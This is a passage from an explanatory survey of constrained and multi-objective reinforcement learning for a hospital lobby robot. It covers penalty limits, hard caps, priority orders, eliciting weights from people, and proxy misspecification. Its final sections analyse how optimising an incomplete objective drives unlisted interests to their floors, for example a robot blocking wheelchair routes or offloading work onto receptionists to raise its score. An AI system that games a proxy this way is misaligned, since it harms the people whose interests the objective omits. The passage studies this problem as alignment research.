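| Success only | 82.2%, cost 12.36 | 91.2%, cost 7.08 | 60.5%, cost 43.36 |
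| Fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.76 | 91.8%, cost 7.50 | 45.0%, cost 18.19 |
| Limit | 86.5%, cost 1.85 | 92.8%, cost 0.37 | 63.7%, cost 8.08 |

Training with the limit cut the total cost across the three tasks by 84% compared with training for success only, and the robot succeeded slightly more often. (For the combined task, another table in the paper gives the cost as 8.98, which would make the cut 82%.) The paper also compared several fixed penalties, and none that met the limit matched the success rate of the adjustable penalty.

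In principle, a fixed penalty equal to the multiplier's final value should favour the same policies. An adjustable multiplier probably helps by finding that value and by changing the penalty as the robot improves. A multiplier that starts low resembles the staged collision penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested, except that its final value depends on the limit.

The researchers also varied the budget for the finding task. Tighter budgets lowered costs, as expected if a robot uses much of its budget, and the tightest, at 10%, may have reduced success slightly.

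In their other tests, the result depended heavily on the training homes. A robot trained with the same method in single rooms without the special hazards had a cost of 5.01 on the finding task, nearly three times as high. The budget for that task was about 2.3. When the researchers changed the colours, lighting or materials in the test homes, the cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, over budget in every condition. The constrained robot still behaved far better than the one trained for success alone. In tasks designed to be impossible, its average cost was 2.20 and the other robot's was 71.68, largely because the other robot kept colliding with things without making progress. Zhang and colleagues also ran the picking-up task on a physical robot, but they report no success rate or cost for it.

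An average cost of 1.85 does not show how many runs had no violations. Tayal and Nambi retested the method and counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without breaking any rule. By that standard, the robot succeeded in 59% of finding runs and 34% of combined runs, compared with 86.5% and 63.7% in the table. The average costs were almost the same as in the original study, so the stricter definition probably explains most of the difference. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) addresses another weakness of totals by scoring how severe the worst violation was instead of adding up violations over time.

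Tayal and Nambi's own method judges each situation separately. Let ℓ be a safety margin, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it breaks a rule. The method estimates

V(s) = the highest value, over all policies, of the lowest discounted margin from situation s onwards

If V(s) is negative, the robot will eventually break a rule whatever it does. Training uses only the task reward where the estimate of V(s) is well above zero, and only that estimate elsewhere. The robot therefore does not have to weigh safety against service when it is far from danger, and a good average cannot offset a dangerous moment.

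In five simulated environments, this method raised the share of successful runs without violations by 9 to 20 percentage points over the Lagrangian method. The safety cost fell by 21% to 74%, an average of 47% by our calculation, though the paper's abstract gives 57%. In one environment, the researchers kept the same safety estimate but used it as a Lagrangian penalty in every situation. Success fell from 54% to 33%, while the safety cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8, so switching between the two goals seems to have helped mainly with completing the task. The safety cost stayed above zero in every environment because the robot relies on a learned estimate that can be wrong.

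Both methods also let the robot break the rules while it learns. In the lobby example, the penalty for discomfort starts at zero, so the robot first learns to behave like Brisk. This is harmless in a simulator but not among patients. *SafeDojo* (2026) notes that many constrained-learning methods require costly and unsafe exploration, and instead trains the robot on runs generated by a learned model of the world. This protects people during training, but the final policy can only be as reliable as the model.

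### Limits outside the reward

Some limits do not have to be learned. If the lobby robot must never exceed 0.5 metres per second, the engineers can cap the speed in the software that drives the wheels. They can also block actions, for example by removing "move forward" from the robot's options whenever someone stands directly in front of it. These limits always hold, even during training, regardless of which actions earn the most reward.

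Dance and Choi (2020) took this approach with a robot that delivers drinks in a café. They capped its speed, its turning rate and the corresponding accelerations outside the reward, because such limits are notoriously hard to impose through a reward. The learned policy chooses speeds as fractions of the permitted maximum, so it cannot exceed that maximum. Five people compared pairs of runs, and their choices determined the caps and three settings in the reward. The same people later preferred the resulting behaviour to that produced by random settings in 28 of 30 comparisons.

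*VLSA* (2025) adds a safety layer to a trained vision-language-action model. The layer enforces explicit limits while the robot runs, on the grounds that training with penalties leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on a model's uncertain outputs.

Engineers can only limit what the robot controls or measures. They can limit its speed but not a visitor's alarm, so a slow robot can still upset people by blocking a doorway. Limits can also conflict with other aims. For example, a robot carrying coffee may have a limit on how hard it brakes to prevent spills, but that limit makes it take longer to stop for a child.

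### When the limits cannot all hold

Suppose the manager adds that the robot must serve at least 30 visitors an hour and tightens the discomfort limit to 8 events. The robot can meet either limit alone, but the best mixture with 8 events serves only 27.5 visitors. The Lagrangian method would never satisfy both limits and would keep raising their multipliers. If the two multipliers adjust at the same rate, we calculate that the robot will average about 29 visitors and 9.2 events, missing both limits. Multipliers that never stop rising are a sign that the limits conflict.

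Planning software runs into the same problem many times a second, and it must always return a path. One remedy is a *slack variable*, an amount ε by which the robot may break a limit in exchange for a penalty. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (Geldenbott and Leung, 2024) combines slack with hard limits for a robot passing an oncoming person. The robot can never exceed 1.5 metres per second. It is also supposed to stay at least a metre from the person, but the planner can reduce that distance by ε, with a penalty proportional to ε².

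They added an *inconvenience budget*, which limits the robot's own inconvenience and not the person's. If c is the cost of the planned path, in terms of distance and changes of speed, and c₀ the cost of the ideal path with nobody in the way, the plan must satisfy

(c − c₀) / c₀ ≤ 0.2

The robot may take a path at most 20% worse than its ideal. This limit is meant to stop it from freezing or swerving wildly to accommodate others, and to divide the effort of avoiding a collision fairly. The planner also penalizes later manoeuvres more, so the robot turns early and the person can see which way it will pass.

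In simulated head-on encounters, this robot always stayed more than a metre from the person. A comparison planner with a much heavier penalty for coming too close, but without the budget or the incentive to turn early, broke the one-metre limit in a few cases. Another method often made the robot freeze, which left the person to do most of the swerving. The study also ran trials with a human at the controls, but used them to show that the planner was fast enough. Dividing the effort equally might be unfair to someone with a walking frame, so the lobby engineers might want to give the robot a larger budget.

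Slack keeps the problem solvable, but the penalty on ε is a weight. If it is too small, the limit has little effect, and if it is very large, the robot will give up almost anything else to avoid a tiny violation.

### Putting one objective first

Under a *lexicographic order*, the robot compares policies on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. If avoiding discomfort comes first, the lobby robot chooses Idle, the only policy that causes zero discomfort events. It would do so even if another policy helped a thousand people an hour and upset only one. If service comes first, it chooses Brisk and would do so however many people that upset.

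A tolerance makes the priority order less strict. The engineers keep every policy whose discomfort is within ε of the lowest possible, then choose whichever of them serves the most people. If the robot has to follow a single policy, they would choose Cautious in this example with a tolerance of 2 events and Moderate with a tolerance of 10.

Because the lowest possible discomfort in the lobby is zero, a tolerance of 10 has the same effect as a limit of 10. The two differ when every policy causes some discomfort. If a parked robot blocked the lobby and annoyed 12 people an hour, a limit of 10 might be impossible to meet, but "at most 10 more than the calmest policy" would still leave at least one policy to choose. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts a journey that must take 30 minutes with one that may take at most 20% longer than the fastest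 possible. It also reports that adaptations of Q-learning to absolute thresholds usually perform very poorly. The value these adaptations are meant to learn depends on what has already happened, much as a lobby robot must track how many of its ten events it has used.

Skalse and colleagues proved that their algorithms learn lexicographically optimal policies under certain conditions, and tested them on three simulated tasks with safety as the first objective. One task was to cross a grid with unsafe squares while random pushes moved the agent off course in 10% of steps. The safest algorithm earned no reward. Any route past an unsafe square risks a push onto it, so an agent that puts safety strictly first has good reason to stay where it is. Two of their other algorithms were about as safe as most competitors and earned the most reward.

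In a second task, a car had to cross a busy intersection. None of the algorithms crashed noticeably less often than a car that acted at random, although they got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because an agent that cannot improve on its first objective still pursues the second. In a hospital, engineers would probably prefer a robot that stopped and called for help. A priority order is useful mainly because designers can ask for the safest possible behaviour without knowing in advance how safe the robot can be. Like the limits above, a priority order applies to the finished policy and does not guarantee safety during training.

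### From a ranking of rules to weights

A single number can represent a strict priority when there are finitely many policies to compare, but not in general. In the lobby, any weight above 10 makes the robot put avoiding discomfort first. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), showed how to calculate such weights from a ranking of social or legal rules.

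Designers define what violates each rule, and every violation counts as −1 on that rule's own objective. An algorithm finds the results of all policies that would score highest under some set of weights. It picks the policy among these that breaks the designers' top-ranked rule least, then the second rule least, and so on. It then solves for the smallest weights at which this policy outscores all the others. Ordinary training with those weights produces this policy.

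The researchers tested this in a small grid world where a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market across the map, and bandits attack in some areas. The first rule was to reach the market before sunset and the second was to avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market passed through one. With only the second rule, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both rules, it crossed the unavoidable dangerous area, avoided another even though the route through it offered more goods, and reached the market on time.

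The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline was the more important rule. Its penalty was probably smaller because the merchant also earns rewards at the market and needs less pressure to go there. Engineers setting these weights by hand would probably have given the deadline the larger penalty, and nobody could infer the ranking from the weights alone.

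The method also covers rules about what to do after breaking another rule. In a second test, a merchant learned to obey a rule that it surrender its goods if it entered a dangerous area and came under attack. The lobby manager might similarly require a robot to back away after startling someone. Designers can switch a rule on or off later without retraining, though they may have to recalculate the weights.

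The calculation slows as the number of situations grows. The sunset example took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital lobby is far beyond what the method can handle. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) have since combined the underlying penalties for broken rules with neural networks, which can handle more complex environments.

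## Learning the weights from people

A strict ranking of concerns would not suit the lobby manager, who will accept some upset visitors if the robot helps enough people. To find out how many people are enough, the engineers could ask the manager how important each objective is. If the manager replies that discomfort is twice as important as service, the engineers might set w to 2.

### What a weight refers to

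Rating one objective "twice as important" as another is a problem because the rating doesn't specify amounts. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney warned against such ratings in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the book that inspired Shi and Knox to have designers ask why each objective matters. In one of Keeney's examples, someone calls clean air three times as important as the cost of achieving it, but a regulator can't tell from this whether a slight improvement would be worth billions of dollars.

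*Swing weighting*, a standard technique in decision analysis, asks people to compare specific amounts of change. The engineers ask the manager to imagine the worst result on both counts, with no visitors served and 18 discomfort events an hour, and to choose one count to improve to its best value. Suppose the manager chooses to raise service from 0 to 40, and the engineers give that swing 100 points. The manager then judges the other swing, from 18 events to 0, to be worth 60 points. Each served visitor is therefore worth 100/40 = 2.5 points and each avoided event 60/18 ≈ 3.3 points. This makes w about 1.33, and Cautious scores highest at that weight.

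If the list also included Reckless, with 41 visitors and 60 events, the manager would have to value the much larger discomfort swing at about 195 points to keep the same trade-off. A manager who was rating importance in the abstract would probably still answer 60, and w would drop to about 0.4, which selects Brisk.

### Two questions for the manager

The engineers can also skip the points and offer trades. They ask whether the manager would accept 5 more discomfort events an hour in return for 10 more users served, and the manager says yes. They then ask about 8 more events for 10 more users, and the manager says no. In terms of the weight,

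10 − 5w > 0, so w < 2

10 − 8w < 0, so w > 1.25.

Cautious has the highest score at every weight between 1.25 and 10, so the engineers can stop asking questions. Further questions might narrow the weight to between 1.4 and 1.6, but they could not change the choice of policy. Both answers were necessary, because the first rules out Idle and the second rules out Brisk.

The second answer matters a great deal because the choice of policy flips at 1.25. Before relying on an answer this close, the engineers could ask the question again from a different starting point. A manager who accepts 5 more events when the hour has had 2, but not when it has had 13, has no single exchange rate, so a weighted sum will misrepresent what they want.

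### Cutting down the possible weights

With more than two measures, the engineers need several exchange rates at once. In the last step of their procedure, Shi and Knox treat this as a search. If there are n measures, every possible set of weights is a point in an n-dimensional cube, with each weight between 0 and 1. An algorithm finds a point near the middle of the cube and invents two outcomes that would tie under those weights. The person picks the one they prefer. If x lists the measurements of the preferred outcome and y those of the other, the person's weights must satisfy

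w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ) ≥ 0

This condition makes a flat cut through the cube. The algorithm discards the roughly half of the weights that violate the condition, finds the middle of the remaining weights and presents another question.

The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of measures, κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the region at the start and ε is the error the designers will tolerate. The formula leaves a constant factor open. If that factor is 1, the logarithm has base 2 and R is 1, then five measures with a tolerance of 0.01 take about 45 questions. Making the tolerance ten times smaller raises this to about 61, while doubling the number of measures raises it to about 100. Adding measures can therefore require many more questions than increasing precision, which is another reason to prune the list before the questions begin.

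Because the outcomes are invented, the engineers can round the numbers and keep the choices close to situations the person knows. But the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum and that the person uses one fixed set of weights for every answer. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers never conflict. This is because each question concerns only weights that all the earlier answers have left open, so the method also can't detect a mistaken answer. If the manager accepted 8 events for 10 users by mistake, the algorithm would discard every weight above 1.25, including the correct one, and ask its remaining questions only about lower weights. To catch such mistakes, engineers would have to ask some questions twice. Without tests on people, nobody knows how often these mistakes would happen.

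### Tuning by trial and error

Few designers question people this systematically. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. Knox and colleagues had earlier found the same practice among automated driving researchers.

In one study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to train an agent for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry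 or not and thirsty or not.

When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards favoured the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, mainly because most participants rated how good each combination of hunger and thirst was to be in and forgot that the agent adds the rewards up. One participant chose values that look sensible individually: 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is never to eat, because an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at almost every step and avoids the −1 it would risk on the way to and from the food.

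Trial and error also led participants to reject good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs and submitted one that gave 1,031. In a separate test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A weight that works in the lobby engineers' first training setup may therefore reflect that setup more than the manager's wishes.

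All of this comes from one game, but the game was simple enough that experts might have been expected to do well. Booth and colleagues see the results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal rather than a full statement of it.

### Scoring a reward against a ranking

Designers could avoid some of this by checking a reward against a person's judgements before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares pairs of runs, and the designers check which run in each pair the reward rates higher. The coefficient is

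(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which person and reward agree, Q the number they order in opposite ways, X the number that tie only under the reward and Y the number that tie only for the person. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose the manager ranks Cautious first, then Moderate, Brisk and Idle. This gives six pairs. At w = 1, the reward puts Brisk above both Cautious and Moderate, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. At w = 1.5, only Moderate and Brisk are reversed, and the coefficient is 0.67. At w = 2, all six pairs are in the manager's order, and the coefficient is 1. Cautious is selected at both w = 1.5 and w = 2, but w = 2 also puts the other policies in the right order, which helps if training never reaches the best one.

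The coefficient counts every reversed pair equally, however serious the mistake. In an example from the paper, a driving reward that also scores 0.67 ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a car that stays parked.

Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the game Hungry Thirsty and asked which better matched an expert's ranking of 12 runs. The participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. This suggests that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking, but the "expert" ranking came from the game's measure of success, so the study didn't test whether a stakeholder would supply a correct one.

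A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a harder task and a human expert. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for a simulated moon lander, and one of the researchers, acting as the expert, chose the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips. All the participants could see the total reward that their weights gave to sample clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final weights touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. Both averages are very uncertain because the groups were so small, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

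### Mistakes and refusals to choose

With that much work left to do by hand, it makes sense to let an algorithm fit the weights to the comparisons. People sometimes answer wrongly, so the usual approach assumes that they choose the better option more reliably when the difference is large. Under this *Bradley–Terry model*, the probability that a person prefers the first of two runs is

1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

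where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs. Suppose the manager's true weight is 1.5. Serving 10 more users with 5 more events raises the score by 2.5, so the manager would accept that trade 92% of the time. With 8 more events the score falls by 2, and the manager would still accept 12% of the time. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

Muslimani and colleagues fit the reward to a smoothed version of their coefficient instead. For each pair, it adds

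y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 if they preferred the second, α sets the sharpness, and tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. One badly mistaken answer can therefore do only limited damage, whereas the usual method's penalty keeps growing with the size of the disagreement. They prove that, as α grows without limit, occasional mistakes do not change which reward fits best, provided each question gets the right answer more often than not. In three simulated control tasks, this method did as well as the usual one or better. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it produced driving styles that were easier to tell apart.

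Sometimes a person can't choose, as when the manager declines to pick between Cautious and Brisk. Researchers usually throw such answers away, but *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats "incomparable" as information, because it suggests that the objectives conflict. With two objectives, the paper's model uses the difference between the options on each objective. A preference becomes more likely as the sum of the two differences moves away from zero, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the gap between them widens.

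The dominated policy from the first section served 18 users and caused 6 events. Counting one event as one user, Cautious is better than that policy by 2 on service and by 4 on discomfort, so the manager should find the choice easy. Brisk beats Cautious by 20 on service but loses by 16 on discomfort. These differences, +20 and −16, sum to only 4 but are 36 apart, so the model predicts that the manager will often decline to choose between Brisk and Cautious.

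This lets an algorithm learn several objectives without anyone fixing the exchange rate between them, but Drago and colleagues prove limits on what it can recover. The designers must know the number of objectives beforehand. With two, the answers reveal the objectives but not which is which or how strongly they differ. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can explain the same answers. If the engineers added waiting time as a third objective, they could not be sure that any of the three learned numbers stood for discomfort.

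### Asking about outcomes that never happened

Comparing real runs requires a robot that has already behaved badly in front of people, or a good simulator. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) avoids both with a method called EARS. Two language models, one in the role of stakeholder and the other in the role of facilitator, generate a dialogue about the task that produces a short list of measures with a likely range for each. The method then draws random values from those ranges to make imagined outcomes. It shows pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two measures, choosing the pair whose ranking varies most across the remaining candidate weights. For the lobby, this would produce questions much like the two the manager answered.

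Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS in simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, without human participants. In one set of tests, a language model answered every question in the stakeholder's place, based on a written description of the stakeholder's goals. In the comparison method, a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. Both methods were scored using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, with a known "true" reward standing in for the stakeholder. For an insulin goal that put health risks first, EARS scored 0.85 and the direct method 0.27. For a traffic goal that balanced speed against safe distances, the direct method again scored 0.27, but EARS scored −0.03, which means its ranking of runs was almost unrelated to the true one.

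The researchers could spot the traffic failure because they had written the true reward themselves. A hospital has no such reward to check against, so the engineers would need the manager to answer at least a sample of the questions and compare those answers with the model's. Having the manager answer every question might not be practical, because EARS used 1,000 to 2,000 answers in the tests where the true reward supplied them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people can judge outcomes that could never occur, such as an hour in which the robot serves forty visitors without moving.

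### Leaving the weight open

Engineers can also train the robot before anyone has chosen the weights. de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation Incorporating Demonstrations*, trained one policy that takes the weights as input along with sensor readings. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions always count fully. The user can shift the remaining weight among keeping away from a person, arriving quickly and imitating a demonstrated path. The robot trained with many settings, so it can change its behaviour immediately when the user changes them.

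In simulation, the robot reached its goal without a collision in every test run at every setting. With all the adjustable weight on distance, its closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres, compared with 0.64 metres for a robot trained only to reach the goal and avoid collisions. The policy also worked on two real robots, though nobody rated how comfortable it was to be near them. A program that circled the person at 1 metre, not a user, provided the demonstrations. The main restriction is that users can adjust only what the designers built in. De Heuvel and colleagues would have to retrain the robot to follow a different demonstration, and a visitor who finds a lobby robot too loud could not fix that with a dial for distance.

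With a dial, the manager also has to find out what each setting does. *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) instead offers a set of plans to choose from. Its delivery robots can save time by crossing a lobby where robot traffic is unwelcome, and each plan comes from a different weighting of waiting time against trips through such areas. Evenly spaced weights produced several nearly identical plans and left large gaps between others. The algorithm therefore finds the two neighbouring plans whose results differ most, tries the weight halfway between theirs, and keeps the new plan only if its results are statistically distinguishable from those of the plans already in the set.

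In one simulated example with four robots and 100 deliveries, Wilde and Alonso-Mora's algorithm produced nine plans. The largest gap between results was about a third smaller than with evenly spaced weights, and the plans overlapped far less. But the algorithm builds its menu from weighted sums, so a lobby menu made this way would list Idle, Cautious and Brisk and leave out Moderate.

*Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues, 2024) lets the user describe the results they want. In its example, a dishwashing robot can work quickly or keep fragile dishes low in case it drops them. The user gives a target for time and risk, and a spread around it that shows how willing they are to let the robot try other trade-offs while it learns. The robot finds the plans that no other plan dominates, then favours those whose results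 fit the description. A lobby manager who asked for about 25 users and 8 events an hour would get something close to Moderate, which the menu leaves out. But the manager might also ask for 40 users and 2 events, because the user sets the target before anyone knows which results are possible. The robot may then have to settle for something quite far from the target.

### Framing, disagreement and missing attributes

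All these methods treat people's answers as evidence of a preference they already have, but the wording of a question sometimes helps create that preference. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble. When told that 400 would die under the same programme, 22% chose it.

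A similar effect could easily arise in the lobby. If the robot follows Cautious, the manager may refuse to switch to Brisk because 16 more discomfort events seem too many for 20 more users. That implies a weight above 1.25. If the robot had started with Brisk, the same manager might refuse to switch to Cautious because avoiding 16 events does not seem worth turning away 20 people. That implies a weight below 1.25, so no weight fits both refusals. The engineers would discover this only by asking both questions, which Shi and Knox's method would never do because the first answer already settles the second question.

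The engineers might ask visitors instead of the manager, but visitors disagree with one another. Suppose 60% would accept closer passes in return for quicker help and 40% would not. The result of Shi and Knox's method would depend on which visitor answered each question. The smoothed coefficient would reflect the preference of the 60% and treat the other 40%'s answers as mistakes, because its protection against mistakes relies on the majority being right. To record the minority's objections, the engineers would have to fit weights separately for each person or group and then choose a rule for combining them, such as a sum or a Nash product.

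Asking people more questions won't give the robot a weight for an attribute that nobody listed. The lobby robot counts only users served and discomfort events, not privacy, so it can't learn from answers about those two counts that it shouldn't announce "oncology" to the whole room.

Video clips of real runs would at least let the manager notice the announcement and object, but the algorithm would still have to fit the objection using only the measures it has. If the robot tended to speak loudly in hours with many discomfort events, the fitted weight on discomfort would rise, and the robot would keep further away from people while still announcing where they were going. The conversation between models in EARS might well bring up privacy, but the method then keeps only objectives that it can measure from the robot's observations. If the robot doesn't record who is within earshot, EARS would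 drop privacy at that stage, before the manager had answered any questions.

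## What optimisation does to an interest left out of the objective

Leaving privacy out of the lobby robot's objective does not necessarily harm privacy. If showing directions on the screen takes no longer than speaking them, the robot may happen to keep patients' destinations private. But if speaking is a few seconds quicker, training on the number of users served will favour speaking, and the objective includes no penalty for revealing where a patient is going.

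In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled this process mathematically to find out when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before.

### Four attributes and one shared limit

The model describes the world as a list of numerical attributes, each with a minimum value. A person's utility rises with every attribute. A function C, which also rises with every attribute, measures how much of a limited resource a state of the world uses, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. The robot receives a proxy for this utility that depends on only some of the attributes. It changes the world gradually, always within the resource limit, to make the proxy as large as possible.

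Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content, with advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being as its four attributes. The same formulas can describe the lobby. Let the attributes be service, comfort, wheelchair access (how easily wheelchair users can get around) and staff time (how much time the receptionists have for their own work):

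utility = service + comfort + access + staff time

service² + comfort² + access² + staff time² ≤ 100

No attribute can fall below zero. Because the attributes are squared, each further unit of an attribute takes more of the resource than the last. Raising service from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the resource, and raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

Suppose the lobby starts at (1, 1, 7, 7). The floor is clear and the receptionists have time to work, but visitors get little help. Utility is 16, and the lobby already uses all 100 units. The objective lists only service and comfort, so the robot can raise its score only by taking from access and staff time. It might wait where wheelchairs need to turn, or hand difficult questions to the receptionists. The table shows one possible route, on which service and comfort stay equal to each other, as do access and staff time.

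| Service and comfort, each | Access and staff time, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, as the manager hoped, because the lobby began with too little service and comfort. It peaks at 20, the highest value the limit allows. After that, every gain in the proxy lowers utility. The trade is worst at the last step, which adds about 0.14 to the proxy and takes nearly 2 from utility. A manager who watched only the two listed attributes would see steady improvement that levels off, as if the robot had finished learning.

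### Why the unlisted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 in the paper covers any proxy that is continuous and rises with each attribute it lists. If the world settles into a state where such a proxy is as high as possible, then every unlisted attribute is at its floor. The proof assumes the opposite and finds a contradiction:

1. Suppose the world has settled and wheelchair access is still above its floor.
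2. The robot could lower access slightly. Because C rises with every attribute, this would free some of the resource.
3. The robot could spend what it freed on service. Because C is continuous, some small increase in service would fit within the limit.
4. The proxy ignores access and rises with service, so it would now be higher.
5. The proxy was therefore not as high as possible before the change, which contradicts the assumption.

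This argument does not depend on the learning algorithm or on how much anybody values access. It also does not establish which route the robot will take or how fast. The robot might pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), or it might use up all the staff time first and never reach a utility of 20.

Ending at the floor can be a gain. If the lobby had started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with a utility of 12, the same robot would still finish at 14.1.

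The lobby example is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which optimising the proxy further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which doing so harms the true goal. The second half of the table shows the strong form.

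Past data may not show how optimisation will affect an interest left out of the objective. On quiet days, visitors probably get good service and the receptionists also have time to spare, so service and spare time rise and fall together in the hospital's records. That correlation is little help in predicting the effects of a robot that improves service by passing work to the receptionists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a proxy needs testing under the optimisation it will have to guide. It adds that stronger optimisation does not always make a proxy harmful, because the effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

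### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's better-known result is that optimisation can make things arbitrarily bad. The condition in their Theorem 2 is that, for every level u, the set of states that are possible under the resource limit and worth at least u is *compact*. Here, that means nobody can keep changing an attribute in one direction forever without reaching a state that is impossible or worth less than u.

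By the theorem, this condition is equivalent to a guarantee of harm. For any level of utility, however low, any proxy of the kind described above and any attribute the proxy leaves out, optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or below if the attribute's floor is low enough.

The result is limited in practice because it holds only if the attributes' floors are low enough for the chosen utility level. Utility rises with every attribute, so it can never be lower than its value with all attributes at their floors. In the lobby, that value is zero. Utility can therefore become "arbitrarily bad" only if some attribute can fall without limit.

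Removing the floors in the lobby would not make the harm unlimited. A squared attribute uses as much of the resource at −5 as at 5, so pushing access below zero would use more of the resource instead of freeing it, and the robot would stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Theorem 2 to explain the losses in their own example, but the theorem assumes that C rises with every attribute, and a sum of squares does so only above zero. Their example shows that harm occurs, but not that it is unlimited.

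A different limit does allow it. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), uses two attributes with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

where utility is x + y and the proxy is x alone. If y cannot fall below 0, the robot ends with x at 4.25 and utility at 4.25. With a floor of −10, utility ends at −5.7, and with a floor of −100 it ends at −95.7. Lowering y from −10 to −100 raises x by less than a ten-thousandth, but the proxy still favours it.

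The compactness condition rules out cases where the trade stays worthwhile. In Neth's example, x + y cannot exceed 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Each unit of x the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so utility keeps rising however much x it gives up.

Wheelchair users' access to the lobby and receptionists' time cannot fall below zero. The theorem fits better when the unlisted attribute has no obvious lower limit, as with a debt.

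### Harm that stops at a floor

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for everyday failures of this kind. It is too weak because a floor can stop the decline before utility falls below its starting point. It is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest value, and optimisation can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best possible state, at least one unlisted attribute is above its floor. If this holds, optimising the proxy cannot lead to a best state. The lobby meets this condition because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). *Actual Balance* requires that some unlisted attribute is above its floor today, and that today's state is better than every possible state with that attribute at its floor. Optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they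 are now.

The lobby does not meet Actual Balance at its starting point. With no wheelchair access, the other three attributes could each reach about 5.8, for a utility of 17.3, which is higher than the starting 16. The robot in the table still ends at 14.1, so although Actual Balance guarantees harm, harm can occur without it. By Theorem 1, all the unlisted attributes reach their floors together, so harm is also guaranteed whenever the starting state has higher utility than every state with all of them at their floors.

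Neth also suggests comparing the damage with the effort of developing a better objective. Fully optimising the proxy leaves the lobby 5.9 points below its best state and 1.9 below its starting point. If the hospital could measure access and staff time and add them to the objective with effort equivalent to a loss of less than 5.9 points, that would be better than optimising the proxy.

### Proxies that cover everything crudely

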